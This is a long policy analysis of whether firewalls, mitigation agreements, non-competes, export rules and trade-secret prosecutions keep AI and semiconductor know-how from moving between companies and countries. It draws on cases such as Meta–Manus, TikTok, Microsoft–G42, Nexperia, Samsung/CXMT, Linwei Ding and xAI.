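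Manus described the deletion of customers' files as "part of our separation from Meta" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). But it attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", which it didn't name. These might be Chinese rules, or rules elsewhere that limit what personal data can pass to a company with Chinese owners. Either way, the deletion of customers' files from Manus isn't evidence that Meta deleted Manus's code.

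Tom's Hardware noted in June that Meta hadn't said how it would prove to the Chinese authorities that Manus's technology was out of its systems. Meta doesn't seem to have explained this since. The American order against HieFo at least required a signed certificate and allowed for an audit. Chinese officials may have privately demanded something similar, but if so, nobody outside can check the result. It would also be hard for an audit to detect anything that Meta's engineers had rewritten in their own code after studying how Manus did it.

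### Can Meta still do what it bought Manus for?

On 8 September, a week after Manus announced its independence, Meta launched its own agent, Muse. It can open a browser, fill in forms, send emails and book travel, and users can message it in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta had launched earlier in the year (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). TMTPost counts about 2.8 million downloads in the first few weeks. So Meta now has a general-purpose agent for consumers, which was a large part of what it wanted from Manus.

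It is much harder to say how much of Muse comes from Manus. TMTPost argues that Muse has the "ghost" of Manus in it, since both give the agent its own computer and let it carry out tasks there. But anyone who had watched the Manus demonstration in March 2025 could have copied that idea, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Google had also built agents into their products. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* that it built Muse "from the ground up", but the rest of that sentence is about safety and privacy, not whether anyone on the project had learned from Manus.

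Song cites an unnamed source who said that Meta at one stage asked Manus to work on "lobsters" to support its own agent work. This is apparently slang for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source project with a lobster as its mascot. If the source is right, Manus's engineers worked directly on the kind of product that Meta later released. The source doesn't say what they built, or whether any of it ended up in Muse.

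But Deutscher reports that Meta stepped up its in-house work on agents after the deal fell apart, which suggests that losing Manus left a gap Meta had to fill. Meta launched Muse only about four months after the order. What it had learned from Manus may have helped, or it may just have had plenty of engineers and a model of its own. To tell which, we would need to know how good Muse would have been if Meta had never bought Manus, and perhaps even Meta's engineers couldn't say.

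The order doesn't appear to have restored whatever lead Manus once had. Song thinks the lead had mostly gone by August, because the big model developers had added agents to their own products and OpenClaw had made it cheap for anyone to run one. Manus would probably have lost it even without the sale, although eight months of merging and separating can't have helped. Manus released a new version on 28 September. In the company's own tests, the new harness used 23.2 per cent fewer tokens than the old one and finished tasks in 28.2 per cent less time. These figures compare Manus with its own earlier product, so they don't show how it compares with Muse.

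### Was the order a failure?

Tom's Hardware argues that no ban or firewall can take back what Meta's engineers have already learned, and lawyers made a similar point to Reuters, according to TMTPost. This is true, and if officials wanted Meta to end up no more capable than it was in December 2025, they have no evidence that they succeeded. But they may not have lost much if the software was as easy to copy as Song thinks, because Meta could probably have learned much of it anyway from the public product and open-source projects.

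The order looks much more successful if its purpose was to keep the company and discourage others from following it. Dylan Loh, a scholar at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, read it as a signal that Beijing would act to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking away (NTU, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). In January, well before the order, Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) had said the sale would alarm the Chinese government because founders could draw on Chinese talent and state support and then leave for the United States.

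This account fits more of what officials did. They restricted the founders' movements a month before they acted on the deal. They also moved slowly. Meta was still adding Manus to its products in late February, six weeks after the commerce ministry announced its assessment, and a government whose main worry was leaking know-how would have wanted to stop that at once. The reported demand to remove technology from Meta's systems is evidence against this account, since it suggests that officials did care about what Meta held. They may well have had both aims. The commission has never given its reasons, so any account of its purpose is partly guesswork.

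### Has it deterred anyone?

The most direct evidence is an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, which reports that founders in China are cancelling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise money from American and European investors. The article doesn't name the founders or say how many there are. Other evidence from around the same time consists of predictions. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AP that the ban could deter American technology companies from similar purchases. The Decoder reported that investors with stakes in Chinese AI companies had warned that such moves could scare off foreign backers.

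The sale to Meta had briefly suggested to Chinese founders that they could get rich by building a good enough application, without a model of their own, and selling it to a global technology company. Song wrote later, in August, that this path was blocked soon after it appeared. But Song also called Manus an extreme case, and didn't conclude that every foreign sale or relocation would now fail.

The order will probably deter some similar deals, because founders now know that incorporating in Singapore doesn't put a company beyond China's reach and that the authorities may stop them from travelling, while investors know they may have to return money from a completed sale. It's hard to say how much of the effect comes from the order, because China's new rules on outbound investment discourage the same deals. A count of relocations and foreign sales before and after April 2026 would help, but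 none seems to exist.

Deterrence could also work against China. Song contrasts Manus with Genspark, another agent company with a Chinese team, which has been headquartered in Palo Alto, California, from the start and so had no Chinese operation to move. A founder who concludes from the Manus case that a company can't leave China later may decide not to start one there.

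## Do firewalls and mitigation agreements keep knowledge from moving?

A government with doubts about a deal can also allow it with conditions. In the United States, CFIUS usually writes these into a mitigation agreement with the companies. Conditions on technology often amount to a firewall, so the investor owns the business but doesn't have access to everything inside it. Meta's firewall against Manus went up about five months late, but a mitigation agreement can in principle have the firewall in place on the day the deal closes.

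### What the agreements contain

CFIUS lists the kinds of condition it used in 2025. These are the ones that bear most directly on knowledge:

- The companies may not share certain trade secrets, intellectual property or technical information, or may share them only within limits.
- The US business keeps its computer networks separate.
- Only authorised people can reach certain technology, systems, buildings and projects.
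- A security officer whom the government has approved works inside the company, sometimes alongside an approved director or board observer.
- Outside monitors and auditors check compliance, under rules against conflicts of interest.
- The investor and the business may communicate only in restricted ways, and foreign visitors need approval in advance.

CFIUS doesn't say how often it uses each of these measures. Separate networks and access lists are good at holding back files such as model weights, code and training data. They can't stop people from talking, so the measures also include limits on visits and communication. Those limits are much harder to police because conversations, unlike file transfers, usually leave no record.

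### Stock and flow

A firewall's effect depends mostly on when it is set up. Even a perfect firewall blocks only later transfers, so the recipient keeps the material and skill it already has.

Suppose a buyer completes a purchase on 1 January and has full access from that day. On 1 June, the government makes it put up a perfect firewall. The seller has one finished model in January, finishes a better one in March and a third in September. The buyer copies the first two as soon as they are available. The firewall stops the buyer from getting the third model, but the buyer still has its copies of the first two.

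Know-how moves more slowly. Say the buyer's engineers had planned to spend two days a week with the seller's engineers for two years:

- Planned time together: 104 weeks × 2 days = 208 days
- Time together before the firewall: about 21.5 weeks × 2 days = 43 days
- 43 ÷ 208 = about 21 per cent

If the engineers learned at a steady rate, the firewall would prevent almost four fifths of the learning. In practice it would probably prevent less, because people tend to ask about their biggest problems first. It would still be worth having, because even a late firewall is fairly useful for skills that take years to pass on, though it is nearly useless for a model that already exists. If the government had insisted on the firewall on 1 January, the buyer would not have had the models or the 43 days of learning.

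### How officials police them

CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, down from 242 a year earlier according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials made 40 site visits in 2025. They made 79 in 2024, according to the *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) by Wiley, another law firm. If visits were spread evenly, each agreement would get one about every six years at the 2025 rate and every three years at the 2024 rate.

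On a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and systems, and check physical and electronic access controls. Between visits, they depend on the company's own reports, the security officer and outside monitors. A security officer who works in the building every day may notice more than an inspector who comes for an afternoon, but this system relies heavily on people whom the company pays.

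Officials found breaches on some of their 2025 visits, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, yet CFIUS reported no penalties. Pillsbury warns that this doesn't prove CFIUS imposed none. Wiley sees a less strident approach to enforcement, while Pillsbury thinks CFIUS was short of staff after lapses in government funding. Both could be right, and either would make it easier for a company to hide a breach.

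CFIUS enforcement had been much tougher the year before. CFIUS lists four penalties for 2024, three of them for breaches of mitigation agreements. The largest was $60 million, against T-Mobile US, which had signed an agreement in 2018 over its merger with Sprint and the foreign ownership of the combined company. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take proper measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and didn't report some of the incidents promptly. It concluded that this had harmed national security. T-Mobile gave a milder account, saying that technical problems had affected a few requests for information from law enforcement agencies (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

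The fine came about three years after the breach ended. It may make T-Mobile and others more careful, but it couldn't take the data back from anyone who had seen it.

An $18 million penalty is more relevant to AI companies, although CFIUS doesn't name the parties. A foreign company was buying assets from a US business, and the agreement required certain sensitive assets to go into a protected subsidiary. The parties failed to ensure that this happened when the deal closed. CFIUS said that the buyer could have gained access to the assets, but not that it did. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. One day of access would be enough to copy model weights.

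In the third case, which the company settled for $8.5 million, the majority shareholders had organised the removal of all the independent directors, who were supposed to oversee them. That left the company with no security director and no working security committee. The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had passed intellectual property to third parties.

CFIUS responds to some breaches with only a letter, which it says it generally reserves for first offences that were inadvertent, limited and harmless. Its examples include a company that failed to keep protected information on a separate network, and another that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. The public record contains only the breaches that officials discovered and chose to describe, so we can't tell from it how many firewalls leak.

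### TikTok

The best-documented attempt to build a firewall inside a technology company is probably TikTok's. The main worry was that the Chinese government might obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched, and engineering secrets were a smaller concern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought the video app musical.ly in 2017, gained 80 million monthly US users and used them to launch TikTok in the United States. In 2020 the President ordered ByteDance to divest.

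ByteDance instead proposed a firewall called Project Texas. TikTok would keep US users' data on servers run by the American company Oracle, and a separate unit, U.S. Data Security (USDS), would control access to it. CFIUS never signed the proposal, but TikTok carried out much of it voluntarily. The firewall therefore lacked the fines and inspections that back a mitigation agreement.

According to the Congressional Research Service, TikTok's chief executive testified in 2023 that ByteDance had kept at least seven years of US users' data in China. He also said that TikTok had begun to delete older US data from servers outside Oracle's control. Even if the company deleted all of the data, any recommendation model that ByteDance had already trained on it would retain the patterns learned from it.

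Information seems to have kept flowing, too. USDS had its own version of Lark, the company's internal chat system, on Oracle's servers. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that the team rarely used it because they had to work with the rest of TikTok, where nobody else could see it. The team used the general version instead, which ByteDance controlled from China. According to an article carried by techyes, The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had informally relaxed the data-sharing rules from the spring of 2023 and told US staff to share data with colleagues elsewhere, including at ByteDance. A former employee said in the same article that the company had done a lot to separate the underlying technology.

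These accounts come mostly from former staff, some of them anonymous, and TikTok had reasons to dispute them. But the problem with the chat system is easy to believe, because a firewall makes ordinary work harder and staff who still run a joint product will look for a way around it. Two AI teams in the same position would do so too.

In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting. This led in January 2026 to a majority-American-owned joint venture, in which ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement looks a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years before: Oracle hosts the data, and the venture reviews the code and retrains the recommendation algorithm on US users' data.

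ByteDance still owns that algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture. The law had ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owners. In a letter to the venture, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law, argues that the licence is such a relationship. He also doubts the safeguards. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines of code, and the Justice Department had told a court that Oracle expected a review to take three years. A reviewer might not recognise a subtle change that favoured some videos over others. If ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, the venture would have to either install it without reviewing it or leave users exposed during the review.

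Retraining could remove some of ByteDance's influence, but Markey complains that the venture hasn't explained which parts it will retrain or when. FDD (2026), a think tank critical of the deal, says TikTok was already retraining its system on American data before the deal.

TikTok's US staff have also split, with some going to the venture and others to a company that ByteDance still owns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*. ByteDance's side keeps advertising and online shopping, the Center for American Progress notes. So former colleagues now work at two companies that have to cooperate every day, much as they did under Project Texas.

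In August 2026 the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices, and the Justice Department said that TikTok now operated independently of ByteDance, according to *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (The Straits Times, 2026). *White House lifts TikTok ban on government devices* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that a Justice Department opinion from July said TikTok had "revised the content recommendation algorithm" and its cybersecurity programme. But the opinion dealt with the safety of federal information on those devices, which is a narrower question than whether ByteDance can still influence what Americans see.

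ByteDance gave up very little know-how. It kept the algorithm, the patents and other rights in it, and the engineers who built it. But the deal put a second copy of the algorithm under American control. If the licence ever ends, ByteDance will face the problem that American officials usually worry about, because another company's engineers will have spent years reading its code.

### Microsoft and G42

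Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is a better test of conditions set before a transfer. G42 had used Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese companies, and American officials feared that US technology would pass through it to China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

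The conditions covered equipment, staff and models. The New York Times reported at the time that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Axios reported in December 2024 that when the US government later licensed advanced chips for a data centre that Microsoft runs in the Emirates, it required Microsoft to keep out people on a US trade blacklist and people from countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

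The models were the hardest part to protect. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a later stage of the deal might involve sending model weights abroad, with the US government's approval. Microsoft could encrypt the weights in transit, but had no practical way to keep them encrypted while a model was running. One alternative was to put the chips and the weights in a separate, locked part of the data centre and limit who could go in.

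Microsoft and the two governments agreed the rules before the most sensitive technology left the United States, so the rules covered it from the start. Microsoft also runs the data centre, so G42 can use a model there without receiving its weights. By November 2025 Microsoft was using its chips in the Emirates to serve models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

It is harder to say whether the conditions have held. No theft of weights from these sites had come to light by the end of 2025, but the companies didn't publish the full agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell who was checking or how often. The conditions also can't affect anything G42's Chinese suppliers learned from working with it before 2024.

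### Nexperia

The Dutch government tried something close to a firewall at Nexperia, the chipmaker that Britain had earlier forced to sell the Newport factory. By then, the Chinese company Wingtech had owned Nexperia for about six years. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia, citing a threat to technological knowledge and capabilities on Dutch and European soil. He barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission. An Amsterdam court also suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech.

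Reuters later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the officials were alarmed because chip designs and machine settings from Nexperia's Manchester factory had allegedly gone to a Chinese factory linked to Zhang. Equipment from Hamburg was allegedly due to follow. Wingtech rejected the accusations. If they were true, the order came in time to keep the equipment in Hamburg but too late to stop the transfer of the Manchester designs.

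The order also led to a shortage of chips and a split between Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit, neither of which the minister can have wanted. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of them to China, where workers cut them up and packaged them as chips. China responded to the order by restricting exports from those plants, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of parts. The Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers and said they could refuse instructions from elsewhere. When the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers in late October, the Chinese unit kept selling from its stocks and looked for Chinese suppliers.

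Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with the Chinese government, but the court's suspension of Zhang stayed in force. Seven weeks of intervention had left the company split into two hostile halves. The Chinese half had a working factory, trained staff and nearby customers, and Dutch ministers could not send inspectors there. But it lacked wafers, which the headquarters could withhold because they are physical goods that a factory uses up. Model weights, once in China, would have kept working without further deliveries.

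### Does it help to sign first?

A defender of mitigation agreements could fairly object that the barriers at Nexperia and TikTok went up years after the foreign owner arrived. If the companies sign an agreement before anyone gets access, and the barrier works from the first day, the recipient has no stock of knowledge to keep. Waiting periods before a deal closes serve the same purpose. This is the strongest argument for such agreements, and the arithmetic of the five-month example supports it.

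But signing an agreement early only helps if the companies comply with it. The parties who paid $18 million had an agreement when their deal closed, and the assets still did not go where they should have. T-Mobile signed in 2018 and let unauthorised people reach sensitive data from 2020. When no knowledge has moved yet, everything depends on controlling later transfers, and someone has to keep doing so for as long as the secret is valuable.

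An investor who only wants a share of the profits loses little by staying behind a firewall. But a technology company that buys a laboratory normally wants to learn from it, and a firewall strict enough to prevent this removes much of the reason for the purchase. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* makes a similar point about mitigation in general, that the terms that would satisfy CFIUS may leave a deal that isn't worth doing. Abandoning a deal is the most reliable way to keep knowledge in place, and in 2025 the parties abandoned seven after CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or proposed some that they wouldn't accept.

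In February 2025 the White House published its America First Investment Policy, which aims to end open-ended mitigation agreements for investors from countries the US regards as foreign adversaries. The policy calls for concrete actions that a company can finish by a set time, in place of "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations".

CFIUS used mitigation agreements to clear about 7 per cent of notified deals in 2025, down from roughly 15 per cent in 2023. Dechert points out that the share had already fallen to about 8 per cent in 2024, before the policy, and that the numbers don't show what caused the decline.

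The complaint about cost is reasonable, especially when officials can visit only 40 sites a year. But actions with an end date work much better for existing data and assets than for the continuing flow of knowledge. A company can finish moving its data to another server, selling a subsidiary or deleting a set of files, but it has to keep its engineers away from its owner's engineers for as long as the owner holds its stake. If CFIUS now blocks deals that it would once have approved with ongoing restrictions, the policy will probably hold back more knowledge than the old agreements did. If it approves the same deals with a short list of tasks, the investor will be free to start learning once the company has completed them.

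Most of the old mitigation agreements are still in force for now. CFIUS ended 23 in 2025, down from 25 in 2024, but it also signed new ones, so the total fell by eight. At that rate, it would take almost thirty years to reach zero.

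## Can people be kept from using what they know?

A firewall binds companies, so it no longer covers an engineer who resigns. She takes her skill to her next job, and no court can order her to forget it. The available tools instead restrict her access to particular employers, countries or documents, usually for a limited time.

### Contracts and trade-secret law

Under a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set period after leaving, often six months to two years. If she breaks the promise, her old employer can ask a court to stop her. Some employers pay people to stay idle during this period, an arrangement the British call garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its British AI staff, who stayed on the payroll.

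Leads in AI can last only months, so a researcher who knows one unreleased technique may find after a year that everyone else has it too. But her general ability to run a large training job will probably still be valuable, unless it fades without practice.

Nearly all non-competes are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Since 2024 this has applied even to contracts signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule and the commission later dropped its appeal. In the rest of the country, enforcement depends on each state's law.

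California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets an employer in some other states argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets because her new job is so similar to the old one. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a California court refused to adopt the doctrine because it would in effect turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes.

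Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a job. The judge can attach conditions to the job, but must base them on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "and not merely on the information the person knows". A judge can therefore attach conditions if the person has copied files, but not if they have only learned a lot.

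Prosecutors face the same problem. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes two relevant offences under US law: theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and economic espionage, which carries up to 15 but requires a connection to a foreign state. Both offences require a specific secret, and general skill doesn't qualify. A memorised formula can qualify, but memorising it leaves no upload log to show a jury.

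### Export rules that apply to people

US export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The company needs a licence if sending the same information to China would need one. A spoken explanation can count, so this is one of the few rules that apply to know-how when one person passes it to another.

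The rule has large gaps. It doesn't apply to permanent residents or refugees, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can learn whatever an American colleague can. It exempts published information and most university research. The Commerce Department's 2022 and 2023 controls on advanced AI chips also exempted deemed exports from their new licence requirements. And the rule controls only the teaching. An engineer who learns something lawfully and then goes home may need another licence to pass it on, but officials are unlikely to find out that it was shared.

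A second rule restricts what Americans may do abroad. Since October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. For DRAM, the main working memory in computers, the rule covered manufacturing processes of 18 nanometres or less (a label for the process generation, with smaller numbers being newer). American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 US citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

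Like a firewall set up late, this rule stops further help but doesn't stop people from using what they have already been taught. It also doesn't cover a Taiwanese or Korean expert who works in China, and an American can escape it by giving up citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, appears to have done so, since AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen and earlier reports listed him as American.

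### Travel limits

China restricts AI staff more directly. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The exit bans on two Manus founders took this policy further. Taiwan requires some people who have worked on government-funded key technologies to get approval before traveling to China.

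The US government generally can't keep a citizen or resident from leaving the country just because of what she knows. It needs grounds such as a criminal case, and it can then act quickly. When FBI agents searched the home of the Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2024, they took his passport the day before his flight to Beijing.

### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song's career tested how far a court order can limit one person's use of his expertise. Liang spent about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, and became one of its senior research directors. He left in February 2009 with a two-year non-compete. During those two years he taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and he formally joined Samsung in July 2011, after the non-compete had expired.

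TSMC sued that autumn. In 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, from disclosing TSMC's secrets, and from passing on information about its research staff. The last restriction would have made it harder for Samsung to recruit his old team. The Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015, when the employment ban had only about four months left.

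By then Samsung was making 14-nanometre chips in volume. It had started before TSMC did with its comparable process, and it supplied some of the processors for that year's iPhone. According to Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine, a comparison TSMC commissioned found that Samsung's chips had grown more like TSMC's with each generation.

In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The Taiwanese order had expired, and it had applied only to Samsung. SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. In a December 2020 resignation letter (he stayed), Liang wrote that his team had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, work that normally takes a decade or more. The analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip on sale in 2022, and another in a Huawei phone in 2023.

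No one can say how much of this was Liang's doing, because Samsung and SMIC both employed thousands of other engineers and spent billions of dollars. Still, two companies in a row made unusually fast progress after hiring him, and the courts delayed him very little. A lack of equipment has held SMIC back more than any order against Liang did. The company can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, because the Dutch government won't let their only maker sell them to China. SMIC has had to use older machines and extra printing steps, which raise its costs.

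### Samsung and CXMT

South Korea relies more on prison. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing its 18-nanometre DRAM process. The process leaked in 2016 to CXMT, a new memory company in Hefei, China, according to Yu Ji-hye (유지혜, 2026) in *'수십조원 피해' 메모리 기술 유출* (roughly "Memory technology leak, 'tens of trillions of won in damage'").

The information that moved was a list of chipmaking steps with the settings for each, the industry's closest equivalent to an AI training recipe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes a Korean court's account of a plan called "Project Hefei" and a recipe of 620 steps. Korean prosecutors said in December 2025 that one researcher had copied out process details by hand before he left. Copying by hand leaves no trace in a company's computer logs, though investigators can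 still find the paper.

CXMT, a Chinese memory chipmaker, obtained Samsung technology along with people who knew how to use it. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports testimony from a former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, who had worked there for almost three decades, that CXMT used the technology to skip years of research. A former Samsung manager appealing against his sentence also admitted in court that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, as Chae Seok-won (채석원, 2026) reported in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (roughly "'100 per cent Samsung's': how a well-known Chinese chipmaker makes its products"). If he hoped for a shorter sentence, he had a reason to confess, so his admission is weaker evidence than a technical comparison would be. CXMT had also lawfully bought technical files from the remains of Qimonda, a bankrupt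 German memory maker.

Korean courts sent people to prison, in one case for six years and four months, but this was about ten years after the leak, and CXMT was by then a large manufacturer. Yu puts its share of the world DRAM market at about 5 per cent and Tom's Hardware puts it at 10, either of which means mass production. The courts could imprison Korean engineers, but they had no practical way to stop a factory in Hefei from using the process.

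### Linwei Ding

In the best-documented AI case, the government recovered much of what was taken and the recipient seems to have gained very little. Linwei Ding worked at Google on the systems that join thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Copying the material this way removed the labels that Google's monitoring software scanned for. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China's account of the trial, and the government said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

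The chairman of a Chinese start-up that had offered Ding a job asked him to tell its engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that the documents were covered, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left. He was right about general skill, but the law can protect specific secrets even in someone's memory.

A Google investigator found a smaller set of uploads and, on 8 December 2023, had Ding sign an affidavit that he had deleted all confidential files. The investigator then closed the case without knowing about the 14,000 pages. Ding resigned on 26 December. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the affidavit. Google found out the rest only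 because someone told it about a presentation Ding had given in Beijing. His case shows the risk of relying on this kind of certificate, as the order against HieFo does.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He upheld the seven theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex,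 *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions like these are meant for recipients that American courts can't reach. They make it harder for the recipients to raise money but don't take away what they have learned.

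There may not have been much to remove. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and Zhisuan had only two full-time employees besides him. An expert for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. A defence expert might be expected to say so, but one Chinese company had a similar doubt about Ding himself. According to a recruiter, it worried that Google's systems were so specific to Google that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. One investment firm turned down the start-up's pitch because it wanted more detail on how the system would work. Expertise in running one company's machines may be much less useful without access to them.

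### xAI and Xuechen Li

The clearest American court order about a person's work in AI concerns Xuechen Li, an engineer who left Elon Musk's xAI for a job at OpenAI in 2025. xAI accused him of uploading its entire code base to a personal account. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, the company also said he had admitted in a handwritten document to taking confidential material, and had changed his passwords and then claimed not to remember them.

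On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and delete xAI's material (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). Li had to list every place where he had ever kept the material, and he couldn't delete any of it himself because that could destroy evidence. Until xAI confirmed that all of it had been deleted, he couldn't take any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss generative AI with their staff, suppliers or customers.

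The ban on work was severe, but it would have ended once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. Li could then have started at a competitor with all his skill, though he would still have had to keep xAI's secrets. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the judge extended it. Even getting at the files was complicated, because Li's lawyer warned that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. The judge gave Li a day to say which parts he would refuse.

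OpenAI withdrew its offer, so Li never started. This hurt xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI, because OpenAI couldn't have used secrets through Li if he never worked there. Lin dismissed that lawsuit in February 2026 and again on 15 June, when she found xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, and to the questions OpenAI asked in interviews. Lin thought such questions were routine and that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). Published reports don't make clear whether xAI's case against Li himself has ended.

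If xAI had got further, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used what Li took. Beck Reed Riden describes how WeRide, a self-driving car company, proved this kind of use in 2019. A rival founded by WeRide's former chief executive had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another senior employee left WeRide, and an expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. This argument from speed is weaker against a large AI laboratory, which releases new capabilities all the time and could plausibly have developed any of them itself.

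### What happens when the law on non-competes changes

Economists have measured the effect of non-competes by studying states that changed their rules. When Michigan repealed an old competition law in 1985, it also lifted its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. Relative to other states that still didn't enforce non-competes, these moves fell by about 8 per cent in Michigan, and by about 16 per cent among inventors there who specialised in a narrow field.

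So about 92 of every 100 moves that would otherwise have happened still did. This is an average over all inventors, many of whom had probably never signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had was presumably larger. Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, banning non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang, Sakakibara and colleagues, 2022) found that mobility rose by 11 per cent and new hires' pay by 4 per cent.

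The effect on ideas seems to be larger. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) compared American states over time as courts and legislatures made noncompete clauses easier or harder to enforce. After an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement, a state produced 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the next ten years. They attribute much of this to knowledge spreading more slowly as fewer people change jobs or start companies. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company that can hold on to its staff may also prefer to keep its inventions secret.

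A government trying to contain a capability might welcome the slower spread of ideas, but these laws also slow it among the country's own companies and lead some people to leave. In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's change drove inventors to states that didn't enforce non-competes, especially inventors whose work had more impact. None of these studies covered AI laboratories or people who moved to another country, where the effects could be quite different.

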